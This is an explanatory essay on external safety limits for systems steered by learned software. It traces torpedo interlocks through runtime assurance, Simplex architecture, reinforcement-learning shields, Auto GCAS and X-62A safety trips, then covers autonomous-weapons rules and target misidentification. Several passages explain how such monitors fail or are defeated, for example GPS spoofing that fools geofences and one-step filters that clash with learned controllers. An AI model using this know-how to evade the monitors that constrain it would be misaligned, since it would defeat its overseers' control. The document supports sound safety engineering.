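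One of the trial shots went wrong in a different way. The destroyer USS Sarsfield quickly made contact and fired. The torpedo ran out to the target area, began its search and attacked almost at once. Both Sarsfield and Manta heard a solid hit on their sonar, but the torpedo had not hit Manta. The review board declared the run invalid, and people at the trials wondered whether another submarine had been spying on the exercise and got in the way. Nobody established what the torpedo had hit. Nothing in the account suggests that it broke any of its limits, which could keep it within a certain volume of water but could not control which submarine it attacked there.

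The Navy left the seeker out of its nuclear torpedo, the Mark 45. The submarine's crew steered the torpedo through a wire, using the submarine's own sonar, and the warhead could explode only on a signal sent through the same wire. This met the requirement for positive control of a nuclear weapon, but the torpedo could not correct its aim without the crew.

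## Which of these limits work on vehicles steered by learned software?

The torpedo interlocks did not depend on how the torpedo chose its course, because they met four conditions:

1. They responded to a physical quantity that an instrument could measure, such as distance, heading or pressure.
2. The instrument was separate from the seeker.
3. The interlock could block the harmful effect by itself.
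4. Its rule was simple enough for someone to test without running the rest of the torpedo.

| Device | What it measured | Separate from the seeker? | What it blocked | How to test it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arming delay | Distance run through the water | Yes, an impeller | Explosion | Turn the impeller and count |
| Anti-circular-run device | Change of heading | Yes, a gyro, but possibly the one that steered | Engine power | Turn the gyro by hand |
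| Enabling run | Distance or time run | Yes | Steering by the seeker | Run the timing gear on a bench |
| Ceiling or floor | Water pressure | Yes, but the Mark 24's gauge also held its running depth | Pursuit past a set depth | Put the gauge under pressure |

All four limits would work as well on a torpedo with a learned seeker as they did on the originals, but that doesn't make them sufficient. The arming delay on USS Tang's last torpedo met every condition and still did not save the submarine. A limit also has to measure something that tracks the danger, and the distance a torpedo has run doesn't do that when the torpedo circles.

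When the enabling run or the ceiling kept the torpedo's seeker from steering, the gyro or the depth gauge steered instead. Most vehicles with learned steering need a similar backup, because just cutting the engine of an aircraft, for example, would cause the accident the limit is meant to prevent.

### Runtime assurance

The modern version of this arrangement is runtime assurance, in which a separate, simpler controller monitors a complex one and overrides it before the system crosses a stated safety boundary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) sets out the mathematics and treats the complex controller as a black box, which could be a neural network or a human pilot.

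The method needs two sets of states, where a state is the vehicle's position, speed and whatever else affects its motion. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. The safe set, S, contains only those states in the constraint set from which the backup controller can keep the vehicle within the rules from then on. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, so it is in the constraint set, but it is outside S because no brakes could stop it in time.

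Let x be the current state, u_L the learned controller's command and u_B the backup's. Let F(x, u) be the state the vehicle will have reached by the next check if it follows command u. The switching rule is then

u = u_L if F(x, u_L) is in S, and u = u_B otherwise.

If the vehicle starts in S, it stays there. The rule lets a learned command through only if the next state is in S, and the backup, by the definition of S, never takes the vehicle out of it. The argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so it holds even if the network is badly trained.

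Suppose a driverless truck is approaching a closed bridge at speed v and its backup controller can brake at a rate a. It needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so with d metres left before the bridge, it is in the safe set when

d ≥ v²/2a.

At 10 metres a second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres a second every second, the truck needs 25 metres. Let the monitor check every half second, and let the truck be 32 metres from the bridge:

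| Learned controller's command | Distance left after half a second | Speed then | Stopping distance then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 26.75 m | 11 m/s | 30.25 m | Blocked |
| Hold speed | 27 m | 10 m/s | 25 m | Allowed |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 27.25 m | 9 m/s | 20.25 m | Allowed |

If the learned controller holds the truck's speed, the truck is 27 metres from the bridge at the next check. Holding that speed for another half second would leave 22 metres, and the truck needs 25 to stop, so the backup brakes instead. If the backup keeps control, the truck stops 2 metres short of the bridge.

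Some filters make the smallest correction that keeps the vehicle in the safe set, instead of switching to the backup. At 27 metres, braking at about 1.2 m/s² for the next half second would be enough. Engineers often build these filters with control barrier functions, formulas that measure how much margin remains and limit how fast a command may use it up. The vehicle moves more smoothly, but the calculation is harder to do and to check.

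Both designs depend on accurate numbers for calculating the safe set. On a wet road where the brakes slow the truck by only 1.5 m/s², it needs over 33 metres to stop, so if it starts braking 27 metres from the edge of the bridge, it stops 6 metres past the edge. Hobbs and colleagues accept that a large enough gap between the model and the real vehicle invalidates the guarantee. Designers can base the calculation on the worst plausible braking, but the truck will then stop earlier than it has to on most days.

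The backup also has to lead somewhere safe. A truck can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup might be to circle in clear air. For a simple vehicle, engineers can work out the safe set in advance. For a complicated one, that may be intractable, so the monitor simulates the recovery at every check instead. Errors in the simulation grow with the length of the recovery.

Engineers do not have to verify the monitor again each time they retrain the network. But Hobbs and colleagues caution that a monitor adds parts that can fail and gives an attacker more to attack, so they would leave it out wherever a simple controller could do the whole job. They also expect designers to have some confidence in the complex controller before adding a monitor.

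### Simplex and shielding

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral work Sha supervised, describes the resulting "Simplex architecture" as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sorting is a simple example. A fast new program sorts a list, and a short routine checks that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, the computer falls back on bubble sort, which is slow but easy to prove correct. The output is always right, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the new program. Sorting is an easy case because the result isn't used until it has been checked. A truck's movements can't be undone, so its monitor has to predict what they will lead to.

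Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on working machinery and to update controllers while the machinery ran, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). That paper applies Simplex to deep learning in two systems and notes that designers must write a new switching rule for each use. Designers can reuse the proof when they move from a truck to a drone, but they must work out a new safe set.

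Running a second copy of the learned system would not help much, because two copies of a network trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, much as one power failure could stop both of Sperry's gyros. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends backups that use different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, developed a similar device called a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues' *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two versions. One gives the learner a list of safe actions at each step and lets it choose among them. The other lets the learner choose freely and overwrites the choice only if it is unsafe. (A shield can operate during training as well as afterwards, which affects what the system learns.)

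Either version needs a simplified model of the surroundings that is accurate about anything that affects safety. In the paper's water tank example, the model has to cover how the valve can change the water level. A shield built on a wrong model will let unsafe actions through.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates most of the work of shielding a learner in small simulated grid worlds. In one, the learner must cross slippery ground beside lava. Before training, the software generates a model of the world and uses it to calculate, just once, the lowest achievable probability of ever ending up in the lava. The shield then blocks actions that are too risky under a threshold the user sets. In a second world, an adversary chases the learner, and the shield is designed for an adversary that always makes its best move.

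The user never has to write or look at the model, which is convenient and reasonable when the world is a computer program from which the model can be generated. The sea has no such program, so somebody would have to write the model, with assumptions about currents and other vessels, and somebody else would have to check those assumptions.

### Tests on robots and drones

Civil aviation requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would take 114,000 years to fly a billion hours, so flight testing can't demonstrate such a low failure rate. Proving it by analysis is no easier for a large learned system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda that draws on a meeting of specialists, treats complete verification of realistic learned systems as not yet feasible and recommends runtime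 limits to complement testing and partial proofs.

An experiment from October 2026 tested how well the guarantee survives contact with a real machine. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a wheeled robot with several backup controllers, among which a monitor could choose. Having more than one made the safe set larger, so the main controller had more freedom. The researchers tested it in three stages:

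1. They simulated the robot with the same equations they had used to calculate the safe set, and injected faults into the main controller. Looking one step ahead was enough to guarantee safety.
2. They moved to a more realistic simulator, with effects the equations left out. There they had to find out how much further ahead the monitor must look.
3. They ran the real robot, including with a main controller trained to imitate examples of driving. The look-ahead from the second stage turned out to be close to what the real robot needed.

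The second stage is the informative one because the researchers still had to measure how much margin the robot needed in less tidy conditions, even though the one-step guarantee was a correct theorem about the equations. Since the margin came from experiment, it is good evidence of what this robot needs on these floors and weaker evidence for anything else.

A filter can also intervene routinely, not only in rare emergencies. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a barrier-function filter on a drone that a neural network flew through obstacles by sight. In complex simulated scenes, the filter intervened in 13.06 percent of control steps. The task was hard enough that one conventional planner in the paper's comparison got through the obstacles on about 71 percent of runs at 3 metres a second and on fewer than 1 percent at 5.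 The researchers also flew the drone indoors at a range of speeds.

Because the filter intervened in one of every eight steps, it was partly flying the drone. That may be a good way to build a fast drone, but it means a fault in the filter would show up within seconds. If an anti-circular-run device had needed to act on one torpedo in eight, the Navy would have known that the steering needed fixing.

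### Ground-collision avoidance

The runtime assurance system with the best operational record is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American fighter aircraft, but it supervises human pilots rather than learned controllers.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 rolled into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. At about the third shout, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

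Auto GCAS works like the truck's monitor. The computer repeatedly projects the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain plus a buffer. When the projected path is about to touch the buffer, the computer starts the recovery. The F-16 system uses only one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. Engineers could test that manoeuvre thoroughly, and pilots recognised it from their training.

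The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, behind doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The ranking makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough to make pilots do so. To find out when the system should act, the developers ran a study in 1995 in which pilots dived at the ground and recovered when they felt they had to. From the results, they concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

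Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) can prevent 98 percent of these crashes, and credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The highest published count, in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, is 13 pilots in 12 saves, presumably because one aircraft carried two people. That page is undated, so the total may have risen since. The technology moved to the F-35 in 2019. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* shows that airmen were still maintaining it on F-16s in New Mexico in March 2026.

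Popular Science describes two of these cases, in which the system took over from unconscious pilots about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above Nevada. Both pilots would very likely have died without it. These are strong cases, but the count omits how often the system failed to act and how many crashes happened while it was off.

Auto GCAS returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain, so safety also depends on who or what takes over. Both pilots over Nevada regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, so control went back to someone who knew what had gone wrong and wanted to stay alive. A faulty neural network would still have the same fault after the pull-up and might dive again straight away. The monitor should catch later dives too, but a dozen rescues of human pilots provide little evidence of how an aircraft would fare if the monitor had to rescue it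 repeatedly.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

Since 2022, the U.S. Air Force has flown learned controllers on the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 that its Test Pilot School uses to try out flight controls. Edwards Air Force Base's *DOD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* says that one of the companies involved trained its agents with extensive reinforcement learning.

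A system of "safety trips" older than the agents protected these flights. The aircraft has carried it since the late 1990s, and according to The Air Current, a trade publication, it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The engineers replaced computers and software in 2022 to support machine learning, but they didn't change the trips. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called a trip "disconcerting" because for a moment the aircraft still seems to be getting into worse trouble.

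Because the trips did not depend on the agents, the team could revise an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Sha's architecture originally had the same purpose. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Few aircraft programs could change software that quickly if each change needed a new safety case.

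In 2023 the agents flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, closing to within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to use their switch to disconnect the agent. This is encouraging, but even if all 21 flights had been dogfights, the result would be statistically compatible with a pilot needing the switch on one flight in seven. It also excludes automatic trips, which are separate from the pilot's switch.

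The tests have since become more demanding. In April 2026, agents on the X-62A used live infrared sensor data to intercept other aircraft, making 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) describes a parallel program that tested enhanced safety rules, meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users. The Air Force's announcement gives no figures for how often those rules were triggered. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes control barrier functions that researchers have also put on the aircraft.

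By July 2026 an agent was flying a more ordinary F-16, according to DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency. A kit connects the agent to the existing flight controls without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control.

These flights are good evidence that fixed limits can contain a learned controller that flies well most of the time. They are weaker evidence about uncrewed aircraft, because the X-62A's final backup is a safety pilot, who can handle situations that the 200 limits don't cover. An uncrewed vehicle such as a torpedo has nobody aboard to take over, so its backup must be able to make it safe without human help.

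### Geofences and false positions

A geofence is a mapped boundary, in two or three dimensions, that a vehicle must not cross. As with the truck and the closed bridge, the vehicle must turn back or stop while it still has room. A monitor can apply this rule to any learned controller. But the vehicle usually gets its position from satellite signals sent from thousands of miles away, whereas the torpedo's depth gauge measured the pressure of the water around it.

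Suppose the truck's receiver puts it e metres farther from the bridge than it really is. The truck is then safe only if

d_reported − e ≥ v²/2a.

When ordinary errors are at most 15 metres, the designer can have the truck brake at a reported 40 metres instead of 25. This leaves less usable road, but the truck still stops before the fence.

Spoofing defeats that remedy. An attacker transmits counterfeit satellite signals to control the position the receiver calculates, so e can be as large as the attacker likes. In 2013 Todd Humphreys and students from the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated this, with the owner's permission, on a large yacht in the Mediterranean. Their signals made the yacht appear to drift off its route. When the crew corrected the apparent error, they steered the yacht off course, while the display showed a straight track.

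The yacht followed a false position much as a torpedo follows a drifting gyro. A geofence that uses the same receiver as the steering would not detect the error, just as a bearing limit attached to the steering gyro would not trip.

The remedy for the torpedo was an independent gyro, and a vehicle can likewise carry inertial sensors, which track its movement without outside signals. They detect sudden jumps in the reported position but are less useful against gradual drift, because their own errors build up. A constant error of b in measured acceleration becomes a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.01 m/s², that is 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. An attacker who shifts the false position slowly enough can keep the discrepancy within this growing margin of error. Landmarks, radar or a camera can reset the error, but this requires more equipment and, often,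 another learned system to interpret the images.

How a monitor uses an uncertain position also matters. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studied two methods for small drones whose learned controllers kept them apart while satellite navigation was degraded. Both methods estimated the worst case consistent with the poor data. The first used a barrier function to block commands that would be unsafe in that case, and it brought no measurable improvement in safety. The second gave the worst case to the learned controller as its input and did not restrict its commands, which cut near midair collisions by 90 percent.

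According to the paper, the controllers had learned to resolve conflicts over several steps, and a filter that judged one step at a time kept interrupting them. This is a real problem for external limits of the kind described here, though it is stronger evidence against this filter than against the whole method. A one-step check is enough only when the safe set has been worked out so that the vehicle can recover from every state in it, as was done for the truck. Such a set is much harder to find for several drones with uncertain positions.

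Correcting the inputs has a drawback that the 90 percent figure does not reflect. The drones avoid each other only if the learned controller responds well to the corrected inputs, so the protection no longer works for every controller. It is closer to giving a pilot a better map than to fitting the aircraft with Auto GCAS. Correcting the inputs may well save more aircraft when the controller is good and the filter is crude, but it offers little protection when nobody trusts the controller.

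Designers also have to decide what a monitor does when it has no reliable position. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed, because a pull-up based on a wrong reading of which way is up could fly the aircraft into the ground. That rule is sensible with a pilot aboard, but on an uncrewed vehicle it would let anyone with a jammer switch off the fence by drowning out satellite signals. Sperry designed his throttle to close when power failed, and a small drone might likewise land when it loses its position, though landing is not safe everywhere.

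Even if the position estimate is perfect, limits can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. If each boundary has its own monitor, the aircraft may cross the fence while avoiding the ground. A combined monitor could look for a manoeuvre that respects both limits, but it would cost more and be harder to verify, and sometimes no such manoeuvre may exist. The designer then has to rank the limits in advance, and near an airport the fence may keep the aircraft away from an airliner.

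Satellite signals fade out within a short distance of the water's surface, so fake ones can't mislead a submerged vehicle, but the vehicle also can't use satellites to tell whether it has crossed a boundary. It has to estimate its position from its speed and heading, or from sound beacons placed beforehand. Checking a minimum or maximum depth takes only a pressure gauge, so for a vehicle with learned steering, a depth limit is much easier to trust than a boundary drawn on a chart.

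## Do the rules for autonomous weapons rely on the same limits?

Current rules and proposals for autonomous weapons rely partly on the same limits. They restrict how long a weapon may operate and over what area, much as enabling runs and depth limits confined a homing torpedo. Some also restrict what kind of object it may attack and how much harm it may do to civilians, neither of which any torpedo interlock measured.

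### The American directive

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets policy for the American military. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the original 2012 directive, calls the 2023 version the first major update.

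In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision of the policy within 90 days, which put the deadline in early September. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that the government had still not published it in late September. No revision seems to have appeared since, so the 2023 version is the best guide to what the policy requires.

That version requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a "timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version limited the time but not the area.

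Designers must also minimize "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that the commander and operator did not mean to target. The term also covers excessive harm to bystanders. An autonomous torpedo that circled back and hit the ship that fired it would fit this definition.

None of these requirements sets a numerical limit. The directive bases its limits on the commander's intentions, whereas a torpedo's bearing limit tripped at a set angle regardless of what the captain intended. A commander who wants a weapon to search 1,000 square kilometres for six hours meets this requirement if the weapon stays within that area and stops after six hours.

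The directive doesn't require a separate device to enforce the limits, either. A network trained to turn back at a boundary could satisfy the requirement if tests convinced the reviewers, although the same network would then be choosing the targets and policing the area. For most autonomous weapons the directive relies on testing and on senior officials, who must approve a weapon before development and again before the military fields it. (The fuze is a different matter, because the fuze standard has its own rules about independent safety features.)

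One definition in the directive closely resembles an enabling run. A homing weapon counts as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if its users follow procedures that make it likely that nothing except the chosen target is "within the seeker's acquisition basket", the volume in which the seeker can detect something, when the seeker comes on. A crew that drops a Mark 24 beside a U-boat it has just watched dive would be using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the crew dropped the same torpedo into an empty patch of ocean, hoping a U-boat might pass, it would be using an autonomous one. The classification depends on what the crew knows about the water when the seeker switches on.

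Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. In a letter about the directive, US senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Department was guarding against adversaries who manipulate autonomous weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. Torpedo designers mostly had to plan for accidents, but an enemy who can lure a weapon onto the wrong target will do so within the permitted area and time, so the limits cap the damage without preventing it.

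### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, published its position in May 2021. It wants a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon outright: those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and those that target people. It would allow the rest under a combination of limits:

- on the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature, such as warships;
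- on duration, geographical area and scale of use;
- on the situations of use, for example only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- on how far the weapon may act unsupervised, so that a person can step in and switch it off.

The ban on targeting people rests on a different argument from the one for the limits. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR (*Killer robots*, 2026) that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology". If that is right, even a perfectly reliable boundary around the weapon wouldn't help, because the algorithm would still make those decisions inside it. Someone who rejects this moral claim could still accept every limit on the list for practical reasons.

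### What a device could enforce

| Limit | Nearest torpedo safeguard | What a device can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enabling run, though it limited the start of homing | A clock | How long the facts behind the attack will hold |
| Area | Enabling run, bearing limit | Position against a stored boundary | Who and what is inside |
| Altitude or depth | Ceiling and floor | Pressure | Whether friends and civilians stay out of that layer |
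| Number of attacks | None, since a torpedo has one warhead | A counter | How many attacks the situation justifies |
| Target type | None | A signal or shape against a stored pattern | Whether this object is a lawful target now |
| Proportionality | None | At most some of the inputs | Whether the expected harm is excessive |

Time is the easiest of these limits to enforce because a clock needs no outside signal that an attacker could spoof. But a flying weapon that runs out of time has to come down somewhere, usually with its warhead still on board.

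Target type falls in between. A device can check for the outline of a tank, but whether the tank is a lawful target also depends on what is happening to it, and its outline stays the same after the crew surrenders. The ICRC's preference for objects that are military by nature makes this easier. A warship is a military object whatever it is doing, but a bridge or a lorry becomes a military objective only through its location or use, which someone has to establish. Restricting the weapon to warships lets people make most of the judgement before launch. The Mark 24's designers did something similar when they used depth as a proxy for a ship's identity.

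Proportionality cannot be handled this way. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how far fragments will fly and perhaps how many people live nearby, but it has no way to measure the military advantage, which can change within an hour. A radar that guards an airfield matters much more just before a raid than after it, even though the radar and the people living next to it are the same.

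### The Harpy, and why time matters to a commander

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area while it searches for a target. Israel Aerospace Industries developed it, and several countries have bought it since the 1990s. It is a small propeller-driven aircraft with a warhead. It flies to an area chosen before launch, searches for radar transmissions, and dives on the source of one that matches its stored list. If it finds no match, it destroys itself.

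The Harpy's published limits are an area set by the crew, a target type, and a flight time that depends on its fuel. The original version is usually said to fly for about two and a half hours, and the manufacturer advertises up to nine for a later one. The Harpy steers towards its target's radar pulses, much as the Mark 24 steered towards propeller noise. Radar pulses carry more information than propeller noise because radar models differ in frequency and timing, but two armies that own the same model will look alike.

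In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre compares the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. The HARM flies about 90 kilometres at about 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. Because it can't wait for a target, a crew has little reason to fire one unless they already know of a radar to attack. The Harpy's crew can launch it without knowing of any particular radar.

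The longer flight also gives the situation time to change. Suppose a weapon may attack anywhere within r kilometres of a point, for a time t, and vehicles in the region can drive at speed v. To be sure at launch of what might be in the area before the weapon's time runs out, the commander has to know about everything within a distance of

r + vt.

With r at 10 kilometres and v at 50 kilometres an hour, the figures are:

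| Time in the air | How far a vehicle can drive | Area the commander has to know about |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 minutes (HARM) | 3.75 km | About 590 km² |
| 2.5 hours (original Harpy) | 125 km | About 57,000 km² |
| 9 hours (later version) | 450 km | About 665,000 km² |

The last of these is larger than mainland France. It is a worst case, because few vehicles drive straight towards the area for nine hours, and a commander can order friendly units to stay away. Civilians don't receive such orders, or may be unable to obey them.

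The main argument for limiting time and area is that the law of war places the decision to attack on a commander, who, as Hinds told NPR, "remains accountable". The commander decides from what is known at launch. If the weapon operates briefly and over a small area, those facts are probably still true when it attacks, and the commander can fairly be said to have chosen that attack. If it attacks nine hours after launch, the commander has chosen little more than a category of radar and a region.

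Even a small area can be full of people. If the radar is on the roof of an apartment block, the Harpy can stay within its limits on area, time and target type and still kill the people on the top floor. One square kilometre of a crowded city may hold 20,000 residents, while 1,000 square kilometres of sea may hold a single ship, so the size of an area is a poor measure of the danger in it. Friendly forces may also be inside the area. Any boundary wide enough to let USS Tang's crew attack a ship would have contained the whole circular run that sank the submarine.

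The reply is correct, but it counts against using these limits alone, which is why the ICRC also asks for limits on the situations in which the weapons are used. Those are harder to enforce, because somebody has to find out whether civilians are present and keep checking. Keeping a person in charge doesn't solve the problem either, because a person who judges poorly or doesn't care can do as much harm within a permitted area as a faulty weapon can. NPR cites a UN figure that drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, and describes the drones in such wars as semi-autonomous, with people still remotely in control.

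### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They assigned the detailed work to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group's 2023 report concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations.

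From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft repeatedly revised by the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. Under one version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), states should make sure that the people responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". These limits are close to the ICRC's list, but the draft framed them as something states "should" apply and set no figures.

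The chair issued another version in June 2026, and the group adopted its final report in early September, after heavy cuts on the last day. The United States and Russia forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. According to 谭's summary of the same investigation, the two countries also removed requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably and that their users consider ethics. Each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

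The reported cuts were to the text on human judgement and on how weapons should behave, not to the clause on target types, time and area. That clause may still have been changed, but it would make sense if it was left intact. A limit restricts a military very little if each commander sets the figures, whereas a duty to review every target would rule out some weapons altogether.

Türkiye thought even the softened report went too far. In a United Nations transcript, it said that references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued instead that the report understated the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for starting treaty negotiations.

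Support for that step had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from the rolling text. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counts 66 of the treaty's 128 parties among them, just over half.

According to ThePrint, Russia and the United States argued as of March 2026 that existing law is enough. Supporters of new rules answered that it places duties on states and people, not on machines, and so may leave gaps in accountability. Both sides accept that a commander must obey the law of war, but they disagree about whether that general duty is enough when the commander can't foresee what the weapon will attack. Existing law sets no maximum time or area, and a court would have trouble blaming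 a commander for an unpredictable attack. A binding limit on either would at least give the court something definite to check. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports another motive for the Russian and American position, which is that both countries want more freedom to develop such weapons.

The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a set of rules. The ICRC wanted binding rules within a year. The United States proposed five years of discussion about voluntary guidelines, and Israel had also signalled reluctance to accept binding rules.

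Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that most states at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but that by Friday night the "protocol" had become an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News and NPR also report that the parties will "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, which may or may not be binding.

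Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", and it lets the talks continue. But the parties must agree on the instrument by consensus too, so Russia or the United States can still block a binding limit on time, area or target type in 2028. Until then, states that want such limits will have to adopt them for their own forces or agree on them outside the CCW.

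## What do external limits miss when the machine has learned what to attack?

By the end of 1943, Allied escort ships could tow noisemakers about 200 yards astern to draw off the T5, the German acoustic torpedo. The British called theirs Foxer and the Americans called theirs FXR. Both used parallel metal bars or pipes that banged together as water rushed between them. According to *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, one later American model was about 30 decibels louder than a destroyer escort at the frequency the T5 heard best. If sound pressure falls in proportion to distance, 30 decibels is a factor of

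10^(30/20) ≈ 32,

so a noisemaker 800 metres away was as loud to the torpedo as a ship 25 metres away.

In October 1944 the US Navy observed 20 runs by captured T5s and found that the noisemakers gave good protection. If the ship was making 15 knots or more, the torpedo weaved back and forth behind the noisemaker and never overtook it. However, one torpedo fired from almost straight ahead hit the ship, which was between it and the noisemaker. Nobody knows how well the noisemakers worked in battle. Seven of the Allies' 51 probable T5 hits were on ships towing a noisemaker, but the Allies had no record of most of the torpedoes that missed.

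A T5 could chase a noisemaker made from a pair of pipes while every one of its safety limits worked correctly. By then it had finished its straight enabling run, it was at its set depth, and the U-boat was well behind it. The U-boat's crew lost only a torpedo, but a seeker that homes on a noisemaker instead of a ship can also home on a friendly ship instead of an enemy, as a Mark 24 did when it chased HMS Biter.

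USS Tang's torpedo turned back and struck in the wrong place, and a gyro or other instrument could have detected the turn. A weapon can also attack the wrong target in a place and at a time its users allowed. Its distance, heading, depth and running time may then be the same as in a correct attack, so an interlock that measures only those quantities can't distinguish the two.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

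Weapon systems misidentified targets before anyone trained them on data. Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them from the ground. Its computer had classified the Tornado as a missile heading straight for the battery, of the anti-radiation type that homes in on radars.

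People had written the rules behind that classification. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, explains that the computer checked an object's flight profile and other characteristics against a set of criteria. These were "very broad" because they were based on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

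The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

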